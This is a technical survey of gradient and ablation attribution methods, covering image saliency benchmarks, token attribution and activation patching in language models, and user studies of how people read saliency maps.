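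Their answer key covers 10,000 states. It counts the red agent and the green object as important and the empty black squares as unimportant. It leaves out the walls and the two other objects because their influence is uncertain or occurs in only a few situations. The AUC in the table can be read as the chance that a random important pixel scores higher than a random unimportant one, so guessing would give 0.5. The other columns give each map's average total score for each kind of pixel.

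| Method | AUC | On important pixels | On unimportant pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.993 | 82.8 | 35.7 |
| SmoothGrad with guided backpropagation | 0.991 | 83.1 | 84.8 |
| Blur ablation | 0.989 | 86.1 | 77.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.900 | 67.8 | 232.1 |
| SARFA | 0.895 | 58.4 | 42.2 |
| Plain gradient | 0.840 | 56.0 | 278.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.686 | 43.1 | 365.0 |

Blur ablation clearly beat the plain gradient, which put five times as much of its total score on empty squares as on the two important objects. But guided backpropagation did slightly better than ablation and needs only one backward pass. Xing and colleagues retrained the network to make its plain gradients resemble ablation maps, which raised the gradients' AUC to 0.997.

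The answer key records what the task requires, which may differ from what the network used. A network may respond strongly to an empty square because an object could appear there. The plain gradient measures this sensitivity, so its high scores on empty squares may be accurate. Blurring a uniformly black area leaves it black, so blur ablation gives low scores to empty squares far from any object, regardless of how the network works.

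Leaving out the walls and the other objects makes the test even easier. A map that marked everything that isn't black would score close to 1 without using any information about the network. This may explain why guided backpropagation, which behaves partly like an edge detector, does so well. Its AUC of 0.993 is therefore compatible with its failure in the randomization test. The test would be harder if the answer key included the yellow and blue objects, at least in states where they can't affect the best move.

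Katakam's synthetic data avoid the problem of visible objects. Each example has 20 numbers, five or six of which determine the class, and the rest are noise. The correct score for each number is the derivative of the true rule with respect to that number, multiplied by the number's distance from its average. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the correct scores, and the time each method takes on one set of test data.

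| Method | Linear rule | Sparse nonlinear rule | Rule with interactions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 2 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 15 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 33 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.02–0.10 |

LIME did well when a linear model could fit the rule but came last when it couldn't. SHAP beat both standard gradient methods on all three rules but took thousands of times as long as gradient times input. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, had the highest correlations and was nearly as fast as a plain gradient. It multiplies each gradient by a matrix that summarises the gradients over the training data, which keeps the directions in which the model responds consistently and removes most of the rest.

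These results also compare each method's scores with the true rule, not with what the network uses. Katakam tested only examples that the network classified correctly, because it had evidently used something else on the others. But the network classified all of its training data correctly, including examples mislabelled by random errors, and got 8 to 16 per cent of the test data wrong. It must have learned more than the rule, and may have used some of the noise inputs. If so, a method that gives those inputs a nonzero score could be right about the network, and AGOP-IxG would score well partly because it filters out the network's real responses to them.

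### High scores by another route

Zhang and McMillan showed that a map can score extremely well on insertion even when the network no longer reaches its prediction on the altered images in the way it did on the original. They distinguish output faithfulness, where the highlighted pixels control the output, from internal faithfulness, where those pixels do so through the same internal features the network uses on the intact image.

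To separate the two, they built a method that optimises the insertion score directly. It adjusts five soft masks, which replace between 10 and 90 per cent of the image, to maximise the class score at each level. The visible area in each mask must fit inside the next larger one, and the final map is the average of the five. On 3,000 ImageNet images, this method reached insertion scores of 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, compared with 0.431 and 0.480 for RISE. The optimised maps were fragmented, and their deletion scores were worse than those of every other method.

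They then tested whether these scores depended on the features behind the original prediction.

1. Run the network on the intact image and switch off, one at a time, the channels in a late layer whose removal lowers the class probability most. Stop when the probability has halved.
2. Keep those channels switched off and repeat the insertion test.
3. Divide the new insertion score by the original one.

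A high ratio means that the map hardly depended on the channels that supported the original prediction. The optimised masks had ratios of 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet50, so they kept about 80 per cent of their score. The ratios were 0.36 and 0.38 for RISE, and 0.34 and 0.35 for the plain gradient. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels on VGG16 left almost the whole score in place for every method, so the drop depended on which channels were switched off.

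A second test started from a black image. The optimiser had to find a mask that made the network predict a chosen class when the masked parts were replaced with another plain colour. It succeeded for 93 to 100 per cent of the classes on convolutional networks and for 99.5 per cent on a vision transformer. The black image contained no evidence for any class, so the shape of the mask must have formed a pattern that the network recognised.

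Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would move an internal activation further from its value in the intact image. With the strictest version, the ratios fell to 0.36 and 0.42, and a black image almost never produced the chosen class. The insertion scores fell to 0.512 and 0.590, still above RISE's.

The low ratios for RISE and plain gradients suggest that rerouting is mainly a danger for methods that optimise the test score. Such methods are becoming more common. Møller and colleagues, for example, train a small network to produce maps with high insertion scores. They report that its maps also do well on other tests, including weight randomization, but neither that test nor a high insertion score would reveal rerouting inside the network.

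The channel test has limits too. Every insertion step changes the network's internal activations, and no one has established how large a change makes an explanation wrong. Switching off channels can also put the network in an unnatural state. Zhang and McMillan masked patches instead of channels on the vision transformer, and there the ratio did not separate the optimised masks (0.453) from two established methods (0.467 and 0.462). They demonstrated the problem only with plain and blurred fills, and noted that ROAD's imputation might limit it.

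## Experiments on language models

Researchers use gradients and ablation on language models to score how much each word of a prompt affects the answer and to find the internal parts of the model that produced it. A prompt rarely has more than a few thousand words, so ablating each word in turn is slow but possible. A model can have billions of internal parts, which is too many to ablate individually.

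### Scoring the words of a prompt

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* timed several methods on film reviews that a language model had to label as positive or negative. The table gives each method's average time per review on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and its scores on two measures of faithfulness for the same reviews. Higher faithfulness scores are better.

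| Method | Time (s) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.31 | 0.603 | 0.433 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.590 | 0.437 |
| Saliency | 0.63 | 0.568 | 0.399 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 0.585 | 0.410 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 0.559 | 0.405 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 0.592 | 0.420 |
| Random scores | – | 0.551 | 0.412 |

Value Zeroing and ReAGent are the ablation methods. Value Zeroing replaces the model's internal representation of one token with zeros, measures the effect, and repeats this for every token, so a longer review takes more runs. ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a second language model, RoBERTa, so that the altered review still reads like text. In each round it replaces a quarter of the tokens, measures how much less probable the original answer becomes, and updates the tokens' scores. It stops when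 the few highest-scoring tokens are enough to keep the original answer among the model's top predictions. In the paper's experiments it also stopped after at most 32 rounds, which is probably why it took less time than Value Zeroing.

Both measures of faithfulness blank out tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the map. If the map is good, the model's output should barely change when tokens with high scores are likely to be kept, which is the test for sufficiency, and should change a lot when they are likely to be blanked out, which is the test for comprehensiveness.

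Value Zeroing took 72 times as long as saliency and scored only slightly higher. Attention weights, which need no ablation, beat Value Zeroing on both measures. Random scores beat saliency, integrated gradients and ReAGent on comprehensiveness. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, random scores reached a sufficiency of 0.7069 on the reviews, compared with 0.7036 for saliency. Averaged over the paper's five datasets, however, saliency led 0.603 to 0.510, so the reviews may be an unusually weak test. A long review often repeats its verdict, so many random selections of words would reveal it.

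The paper's main criticism is that earlier versions of these measures were unfair because they used the raw scores as probabilities, so a method with higher average scores kept more of the text. On the film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, saliency 21 and Value Zeroing 8. As expected, random scores also got the highest sufficiency (0.132, against 0.087 for saliency and 0.032 for Value Zeroing). The corrected measures raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each map so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words, and then average the results over 19 shares.

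Even with this correction, the methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the words remained. The paper does not establish whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. No method was best on both measures.

Value Zeroing's advantage also depended on the task. It had the best deletion and insertion results on the film reviews, where the tests resemble its own procedure. On yes/no questions about a passage, saliency did better on both tests. Deleting the words saliency ranked highest changed the model's answer more often, averaging 0.296 over the steps of the test, compared with 0.249 for Value Zeroing.

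### Activation patching

Each layer of a transformer language model has several attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. An activation is the number or list of numbers that one of these components outputs for a given prompt. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) provides an example pair of prompts.

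1. Run the model on a prompt that names the city Barcelona and asks for the country, and record the log-probability of "Spain".
2. Run it on the same prompt with Beijing as the city, and store the activation of every component.
3. Run it on the Barcelona prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its stored value. The later layers then recompute their outputs.
4. Subtract the log-probability in step 1 from the new one.
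5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component.

If the log-probability of "Spain" falls sharply, the component carried information about which city the prompt named. This is ablation with a fill value from a real run of the model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite this in *MIB* as an advantage over zeros or noise, because the component only takes values it would have on some actual input. However, the second prompt also limits what the method can find. A component that makes the model answer with a country rather than a river, for example, does the same thing for both cities, so its score is close to zero even if the answer depends on it.

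Patching each component takes one forward pass, and researchers often count a neuron separately at every token. Counting this way, Kramár and colleagues give a figure of 2.7 billion neurons for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Patching them all would take a month at a thousand forward passes per second.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from a single gradient. Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the other prompt, and M(a) the output measure as a function of that activation. The true effect of the patch is M(a′) − M(a). A Taylor expansion around a gives

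M(a′) = M(a) + (a′ − a)·∇M(a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀH(a′ − a) + ...,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Keeping only the gradient term gives the estimate:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a)·∇M(a).

The gradient method multiplies each component's change in activation, from a to a′, by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to four forward passes, regardless of the number of components.

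The same estimate works for a connection between two components, called an edge. It multiplies the change in the first component's output by the gradient at the second component's input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Patching all of them one at a time takes about 8,000 times as much computation as the estimate.

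*Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that edge attribution also needs a second prompt that lines up with the first. Such pairs are easy to write for questions about capitals but much harder for open-ended text.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

The estimate fails if the gradient at a is a poor guide to how the output changes between a and a′. Kramár and colleagues found that this often happens in attention heads. A head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from the others, and a softmax turns the match scores into attention weights. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat at both ends.

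Suppose the weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and the patch lowers the score s from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is −8 × 0.0025, or −0.02. An important key would therefore look irrelevant. The input x₁ in the first section's example function has a gradient of zero for the same reason.

They fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. They multiply the change in the weights, −0.88 in this example, by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes in total.

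Effects that nearly cancel cause a different failure. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the true total is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5 per cent, the estimated total is 0.0025, one twentieth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues use a procedure called GradDrop to find such components. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If a single layer carried the whole indirect effect in a 36-layer model, blocking that layer would give an estimate of 1.00, and the average would be about 0.03, much closer to the true 0.05. This takes up to 36 extra backward passes, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the number.

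Of the three neurons that improved the most under GradDrop, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation of cancelling effects. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have caused its error.

AtP\* is attribution patching with both repairs. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to estimate the components' effects and then confirm the largest ones by patching. Plain attribution patching needed far fewer passes than other shortcuts, such as patching random groups of components, and the repairs generally reduced the number further. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancelled on one prompt often didn't on another.

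### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

Hanna and colleagues apply integrated gradients to edges. They average the gradient over five blends of the two prompts, made by mixing the numbers that represent the words, instead of using the gradient on the original prompt alone. In the attention example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced scores gives an estimate of −0.78, close to the true −0.88. The method takes about five times as many gradient calculations as the plain estimate, but that total still doesn't depend on the number of edges.

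They compared the two estimates with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For each method, they used the scores to select a circuit, a small set of edges that should be enough to perform the task. They then replaced the activations on all other edges with those from the second prompt and measured how much of the model's performance remained.

On subject–verb agreement, the circuits from the plain estimate retained none of the performance until they had 1,000 edges. The averaged gradient avoided this failure because it gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the circuit needed. In a task about categories, such as identifying diamonds as gems, a version of the averaged gradient recovered all of the performance with 2,000 edges, while the plain estimate recovered only about half.

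Real patching was clearly better than both gradient methods on two tasks. In the first, the model has to identify the indirect object by completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Patching quickly recovered over 80 per cent of the performance, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 60 per cent. In the second, the model has to choose "he" or "she" after a stereotyped profession such as nurse. The gap there was smaller and occurred only in circuits of up to 500 edges. Patching was not clearly better at completing a range of years or naming the country of a capital.

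On every task, scores from the averaged gradient correlated above 0.8 with those from real patching, and more strongly than the plain estimate's scores did. The plain estimate, however, ranked the full list of edges more accurately. But most of those edges hardly matter, and the averaged gradient was better at identifying the top few dozen.

### How closely the estimates match real patching

In later tests, the accuracy of attribution patching varied greatly between models, tasks and kinds of component. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared it with real patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For the outputs of whole MLPs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two methods' results was 0.006, so attribution patching's estimates were useless there.

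The paper's own method, relevance patching, used the same number of passes and had a correlation of 0.956 with real patching. The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention heads. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with coefficients from a modified backward pass, which treats attention weights and the factors that rescale activations as constants. This pass does not compute the model's true derivative, so comparisons with real patching are the main reason to trust the method.

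One suspected cause of the errors in these estimates is layer normalization, the step that rescales activations. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 small to work without it. Removing it brought the estimates hardly any closer to the results of real patching, even in the part of the model where it was the main suspected cause.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error on 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that adds the second-derivative term of the Taylor expansion, either once or in five smaller steps between a and a′. The table gives some of their results.

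| Model | Task | Gradient only (%) | One correction (%) | Five steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Range of years | 7.4 | 0.6 | – |
| GPT-2 | Indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M | Recalling facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

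A single correction can make the estimate worse, as it did for Pythia on indirect objects, because the curvature at a may not stay the same all the way to a′. In the attention example, a single correction is too small. It changes the estimate only from −0.02 to −0.10, since the curve bends very little at s = 6. Five steps give −0.92, slightly more than the true change.

The errors on factual recall are harder to explain. By the relation from the first section, the effect of the patch exactly equals the average gradient along the straight line from a to a′, multiplied by the distance. Yet Zhang and Wang found an error of 63.9 per cent for Pythia even when they averaged over ten points. Either the output changes so abruptly that ten points miss most of the change, or the estimate and the patch did not measure quite the same change.

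Zhang and Wang also disagree with Kramár and colleagues about where most of the error arises. They found that the error depends on how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that the curvature at the patched component itself predicts almost none of it. However, they measured this on neurons, while Kramár and colleagues saw saturation mainly in queries and keys, so both accounts could be right for the components each group examined.

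Similar differences appear in models that control robots from written instructions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.946 between attribution patching's estimates and the results of real patching in one such model, GR00T N1.7. In another, π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changing a direction in the instruction would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but real patching showed a negative effect. The paper warns against assuming that accuracy on one architecture carries over to another.

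### When exact patching finds a worse circuit

A method can match real patching closely and still find a poor circuit. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, each method ranks a model's edges, and the evaluation keeps between 0.1 and 100 per cent of them. The score is the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, so 0 is best. The last column, for a model they trained to contain a known circuit, gives the chance that an edge in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so higher is better.

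| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Averaged gradient | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Exact patching did slightly better on GPT-2 but much worse elsewhere. On the known circuit, it did worse than a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used fewer examples for exact patching, which was slow. If so, many rough estimates can be more useful than a few exact measurements.

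They also point out that patching edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. But that would affect the gradient estimates too, so it can't easily explain why exact patching did worse. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

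### Screening by gradient and confirming by ablation

Researchers often use attribution patching to shortlist components and then patch each one on the list. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching in order of estimated effect, largest first. Confirming the top 1,000 components takes about 1,000 forward passes, regardless of how many components the model has. Patching soon corrects the gradient's overestimates, so they do little harm, but a component whose effect is underestimated may never reach the shortlist.

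In an example from Zhang and Wang, a GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task. Attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a shortlist of 20 would have missed it.

To catch such cases, they divide the size of the second-derivative term by the size of the gradient estimate. A high ratio means the estimate may be wrong. They suggest a threshold of 0.3, and the missed head had a ratio of 1.32. On Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only about a third of the flagged components were real failures.

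They then apply their second-order correction to the flagged components. By their count, each correction takes one forward and two backward passes. Patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect, so it seems the better choice for most purposes.

Kramár and colleagues check for missed components in another way. They patch random groups of components that aren't on the shortlist. For each component, they compare the average effect of the groups that include it with that of the groups that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any component the shortlist missed. Patching more groups makes the limit tighter.

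Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. Their method makes 256 exact measurements in each layer.

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron with attribution patching.
2. Patch a small sample of neurons that covers the whole range of estimates, from the smallest to the largest.
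3. Find the median error in the sample and add it to the estimates of all the neurons left unpatched.
4. Spend the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are about 1 per cent of a layer, the reduction was 14 to 18 per cent. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error increased in eight of nine settings.

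The time the correction saves depends on the task and the accuracy required. The table shows the time per layer on Gemma-2-9B, and how long patching alone takes to reduce the total error to 1 per cent of the total effect.

| Task | Error with correction | Time (s) | Patches needed for 1% without it | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.94% | 2.08 | 2,416 | 16.37 |
| Recalling facts | 1.20% | 1.30 | 5,664 | 21.84 |
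| Subject–verb agreement | 0.71% | 1.25 | 32 | 0.43 |

On subject–verb agreement, patching 32 neurons was enough, and the correction only added time. Both approaches also found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. A researcher who only wants to find the few most important neurons can therefore use the simpler procedure, at least on tasks like these.

Kramár and colleagues recommend the gradient for small components, such as neurons and attention heads, because these are numerous and the model responds almost linearly to changes in them. They are less confident about using it for whole layers and suggest ordinary patching there. The results for GPT-2 Large support this advice. The gradient estimates for its MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, and patching every MLP output in a 15-token prompt takes only 540 forward passes, one for each token in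 each of the 36 layers.

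## Experiments with people who read the maps

Researchers also test what people can do with the maps, because a noisy map may still be useful and a smooth one may mislead. In the most direct comparison, smoother maps helped people when the network relied on something large, such as the background of a photograph, but not when it relied on fine detail. In several other experiments, none of the maps helped.

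### A planted shortcut in Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their blur-based ablation maps could reveal that a network was cheating at Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They trained one network to copy an expert's moves while "hint pixels" at the top of the screen showed the expert's most likely next move. They trained a control network the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself. Both networks played at least as well as people do, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

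They then showed 31 students videos of the two networks, first without maps and then with them, and asked which network had the more robust strategy. The table gives the paper's percentages as numbers of students.

| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control network (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| Cheating network | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

The students also said what each network mainly looked at. For the cheating network, 21 of them named the ball before they saw the maps, and 21 named the hint pixels afterwards.

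The second result is stronger. Of the 26 students who chose a network after seeing the maps, 18 were right. If they had all been guessing, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Every student saw the maps second, so watching the videos again may have changed some answers.

The students never saw gradient maps, so the study does not show which of the two families works better. A gradient map might have worked too, since even a speckled map can show that a few pixels at the edge of the screen matter.

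### Predicting what a network will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared gradient saliency with ablation in experiments with 1,150 people. Each participant studied five images with the network's predictions and one kind of map, then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times. Their score was their accuracy divided by that of people who studied the same images without maps, so a score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

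In the first of three tasks, a network told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network separated two plant families by fine features of their leaves, probably the veins or the edges. In the third, a network often confused red foxes with kit foxes.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
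| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the task with huskies and wolves, noise seems to have made the maps less helpful to readers. Readers did significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no map, but the plain gradient gave no significant improvement. Colin and colleagues suggest that a noisy gradient map breaks one large important area into many small ones, so readers can't tell whether the network used the whole background or a combination of details.

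On the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no map, while occlusion and Grad-CAM were not. The occlusion patches were a tenth of the size of the image, too coarse to pick out a vein. People with occlusion maps learned more slowly at first, getting 78.8 per cent correct in the first session against 83.2 per cent for the plain gradient, but caught up by the third. The final scores of 1.10 and 1.13 are too close to show that either map was better for this task.

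SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly on both tasks. With 80 noisy copies, though, it needs as much computation as about 240 forward passes by the count used earlier, compared with about 101 for ablation by occlusion on a 10 × 10 grid. Grad-CAM needs about 3 and had the best score on huskies and wolves.

No map helped people with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because the highlighted regions looked much alike in both species. A map can show that the network used the ears but not which feature of the ears it used, and removing noise from the map would not add that information.

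### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

People who use a classifier usually need to know whether to believe its output. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to judge whether a network had labelled a picture correctly. Everyone saw the network's confidence score, and some also saw a map. The pictures included adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool the network.

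One group had Grad-CAM maps, and another had maps from extremal perturbation, an ablation method that searches for the small part of the image that keeps the class score highest. The researchers had also tried plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The main experiment therefore compares only maps that the researchers had already judged readable.

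| Shown with the picture | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Score and extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Score and three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly between the maps. On dog breeds, people with the ablation maps did significantly worse than people with only the confidence score. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often marked a broad area of the dog's body without identifying the feature that distinguished the breed. On adversarial pictures of dogs, explanations tended to make people agree with the network's mistakes.

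Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, found a similar problem with Grad-CAM in a project with 950 participants. On photographs of birds, people believed 72 per cent of the network's correct predictions and 67 per cent of its wrong ones. In another task, participants used only the maps to pick the correct prediction from four. They picked correctly 71 per cent of the time when the network's own answer was right, but only 26 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Kim and colleagues had no group without maps, so they cannot show how much of this trust came from the maps. The results do show that a smooth, readable map does little to stop people from believing a wrong prediction.

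Results like these are common. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared giving people saliency maps with giving them no explanation. Maps improved performance in 55 per cent of the 47, made it worse in 30 per cent and had no effect in 70 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes. Maps helped most consistently in finding out that a network relied on something it shouldn't, as in the Breakout study.

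The quality of the map mattered less than Müller expected. In one study, people estimated the ages of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. In another, radiologists looking for bone fractures were more accurate with detailed maps than with coarse ones, so smoothing can remove detail that readers need. Müller also cites a suggestion that easier-to-use maps may lead people to copy more of the model's errors.

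### Useful maps that say nothing about the network

One group in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment saw heatmaps from a separate program that marked the most eye-catching object in each picture without using the classifier. This group got 72.1 per cent right on ImageNet, almost the same as the 72.6 per cent with Grad-CAM. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, in their usual mix of easy and hard cases, people with any of the three kinds of heatmap beat the network working alone by 6 to 8 percentage points. About 4 of those points came from having a person look at the picture and the confidence score.

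An experiment of this kind can show that a map helps people do a particular task better, but not that the map is faithful, because people also use their own knowledge of the picture, and a map may help them simply by pointing to the object. A faithful map may also fail to help. Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores were at best weakly related, and possibly negatively related, to how useful a method was.

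In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a task that did not depend on prior knowledge. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a highlight over the part it had supposedly used. Because they had written the sorting rule themselves, they could set the highlight's overlap with the correct part at 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

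People predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, but the difference between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the reader understood the network, let alone that the map was right. Because the highlights were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with the speckle of a real gradient map.

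### Reading against the clock

None of these experiments compared gradient and ablation maps under a deadline. Colin and colleagues recorded how long people took, and noisy maps did not slow them down. In the husky and wolf task, participants spent an average of 208 seconds in total with plain gradients, 221 with occlusion and 169 with Grad-CAM. Across the three tasks, time had no clear link to usefulness.

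Reading an explanation takes time. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which tested explanations for clinical decisions, participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with both text and a visual explanation. They took no longer when the explanation was wrong, so errors did not make them stop and check. The extra 7 seconds are far more than a plain gradient takes to compute, but a RISE map took about 6 seconds in the ImageNet timings reported earlier, so waiting for one would nearly double the added time.

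Time pressure can also make people use advice less well. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that it lowered overall accuracy and made people rely more on the AI. They became worse at telling when to follow its advice with explanations from LIME, an ablation method, and significantly worse with explanations from generative AI. Even without such pressure, the vast majority of participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) did not read every explanation in detail.

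Line drawings may be faster to read than either family of maps. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turned a classifier's explanation of a facial expression into a simple line drawing, and people under time constraints interpreted the drawings more quickly than saliency maps. However, the drawings come from extra steps outside the original classifier, so they may not accurately explain its prediction.

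### Checking what people read into a map

Researchers who study maps without time pressure also draw conclusions that the maps don't support. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about game-playing networks. Of these claims, 21 relied on gradient maps, 16 on ablation by blurring or by masking objects, and 9 on a network's attention. Forty of the claims gave a reason for the network's behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment to test it.

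Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims of their own by changing the game itself. One concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the player has to avoid enemies. Enemies near the player seemed brighter in the maps, which suggested that the network had learned to detect nearby enemies in order to avoid them. The researchers tested this claim in two stages.

1. They recorded 1,000 frames of play, and for each of the five enemies compared its distance from the player with its brightness in the map.
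2. They moved the highlighted enemies closer to the player or further away, and computed new maps. If the claim was right, an enemy should become brighter as it approached.

In the recorded frames, brightness in the blur-based maps correlated weakly with distance in the expected direction (−0.19 to −0.32), and distance accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in brightness. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one enemy showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. Maps made by masking whole objects gave correlations close to zero at this stage, and gradient maps did not support the claim either.

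The maps may still have been faithful, because the network could have used the enemies' positions in a way that had little to do with their distance from the player. The mistake was in the natural interpretation of the bright spots, which a viewer with only a few seconds cannot check. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that important objects in Atari games often stand out sharply from a plain background. This may make the mistake easier, because a map that highlighted anything conspicuous would look convincing.

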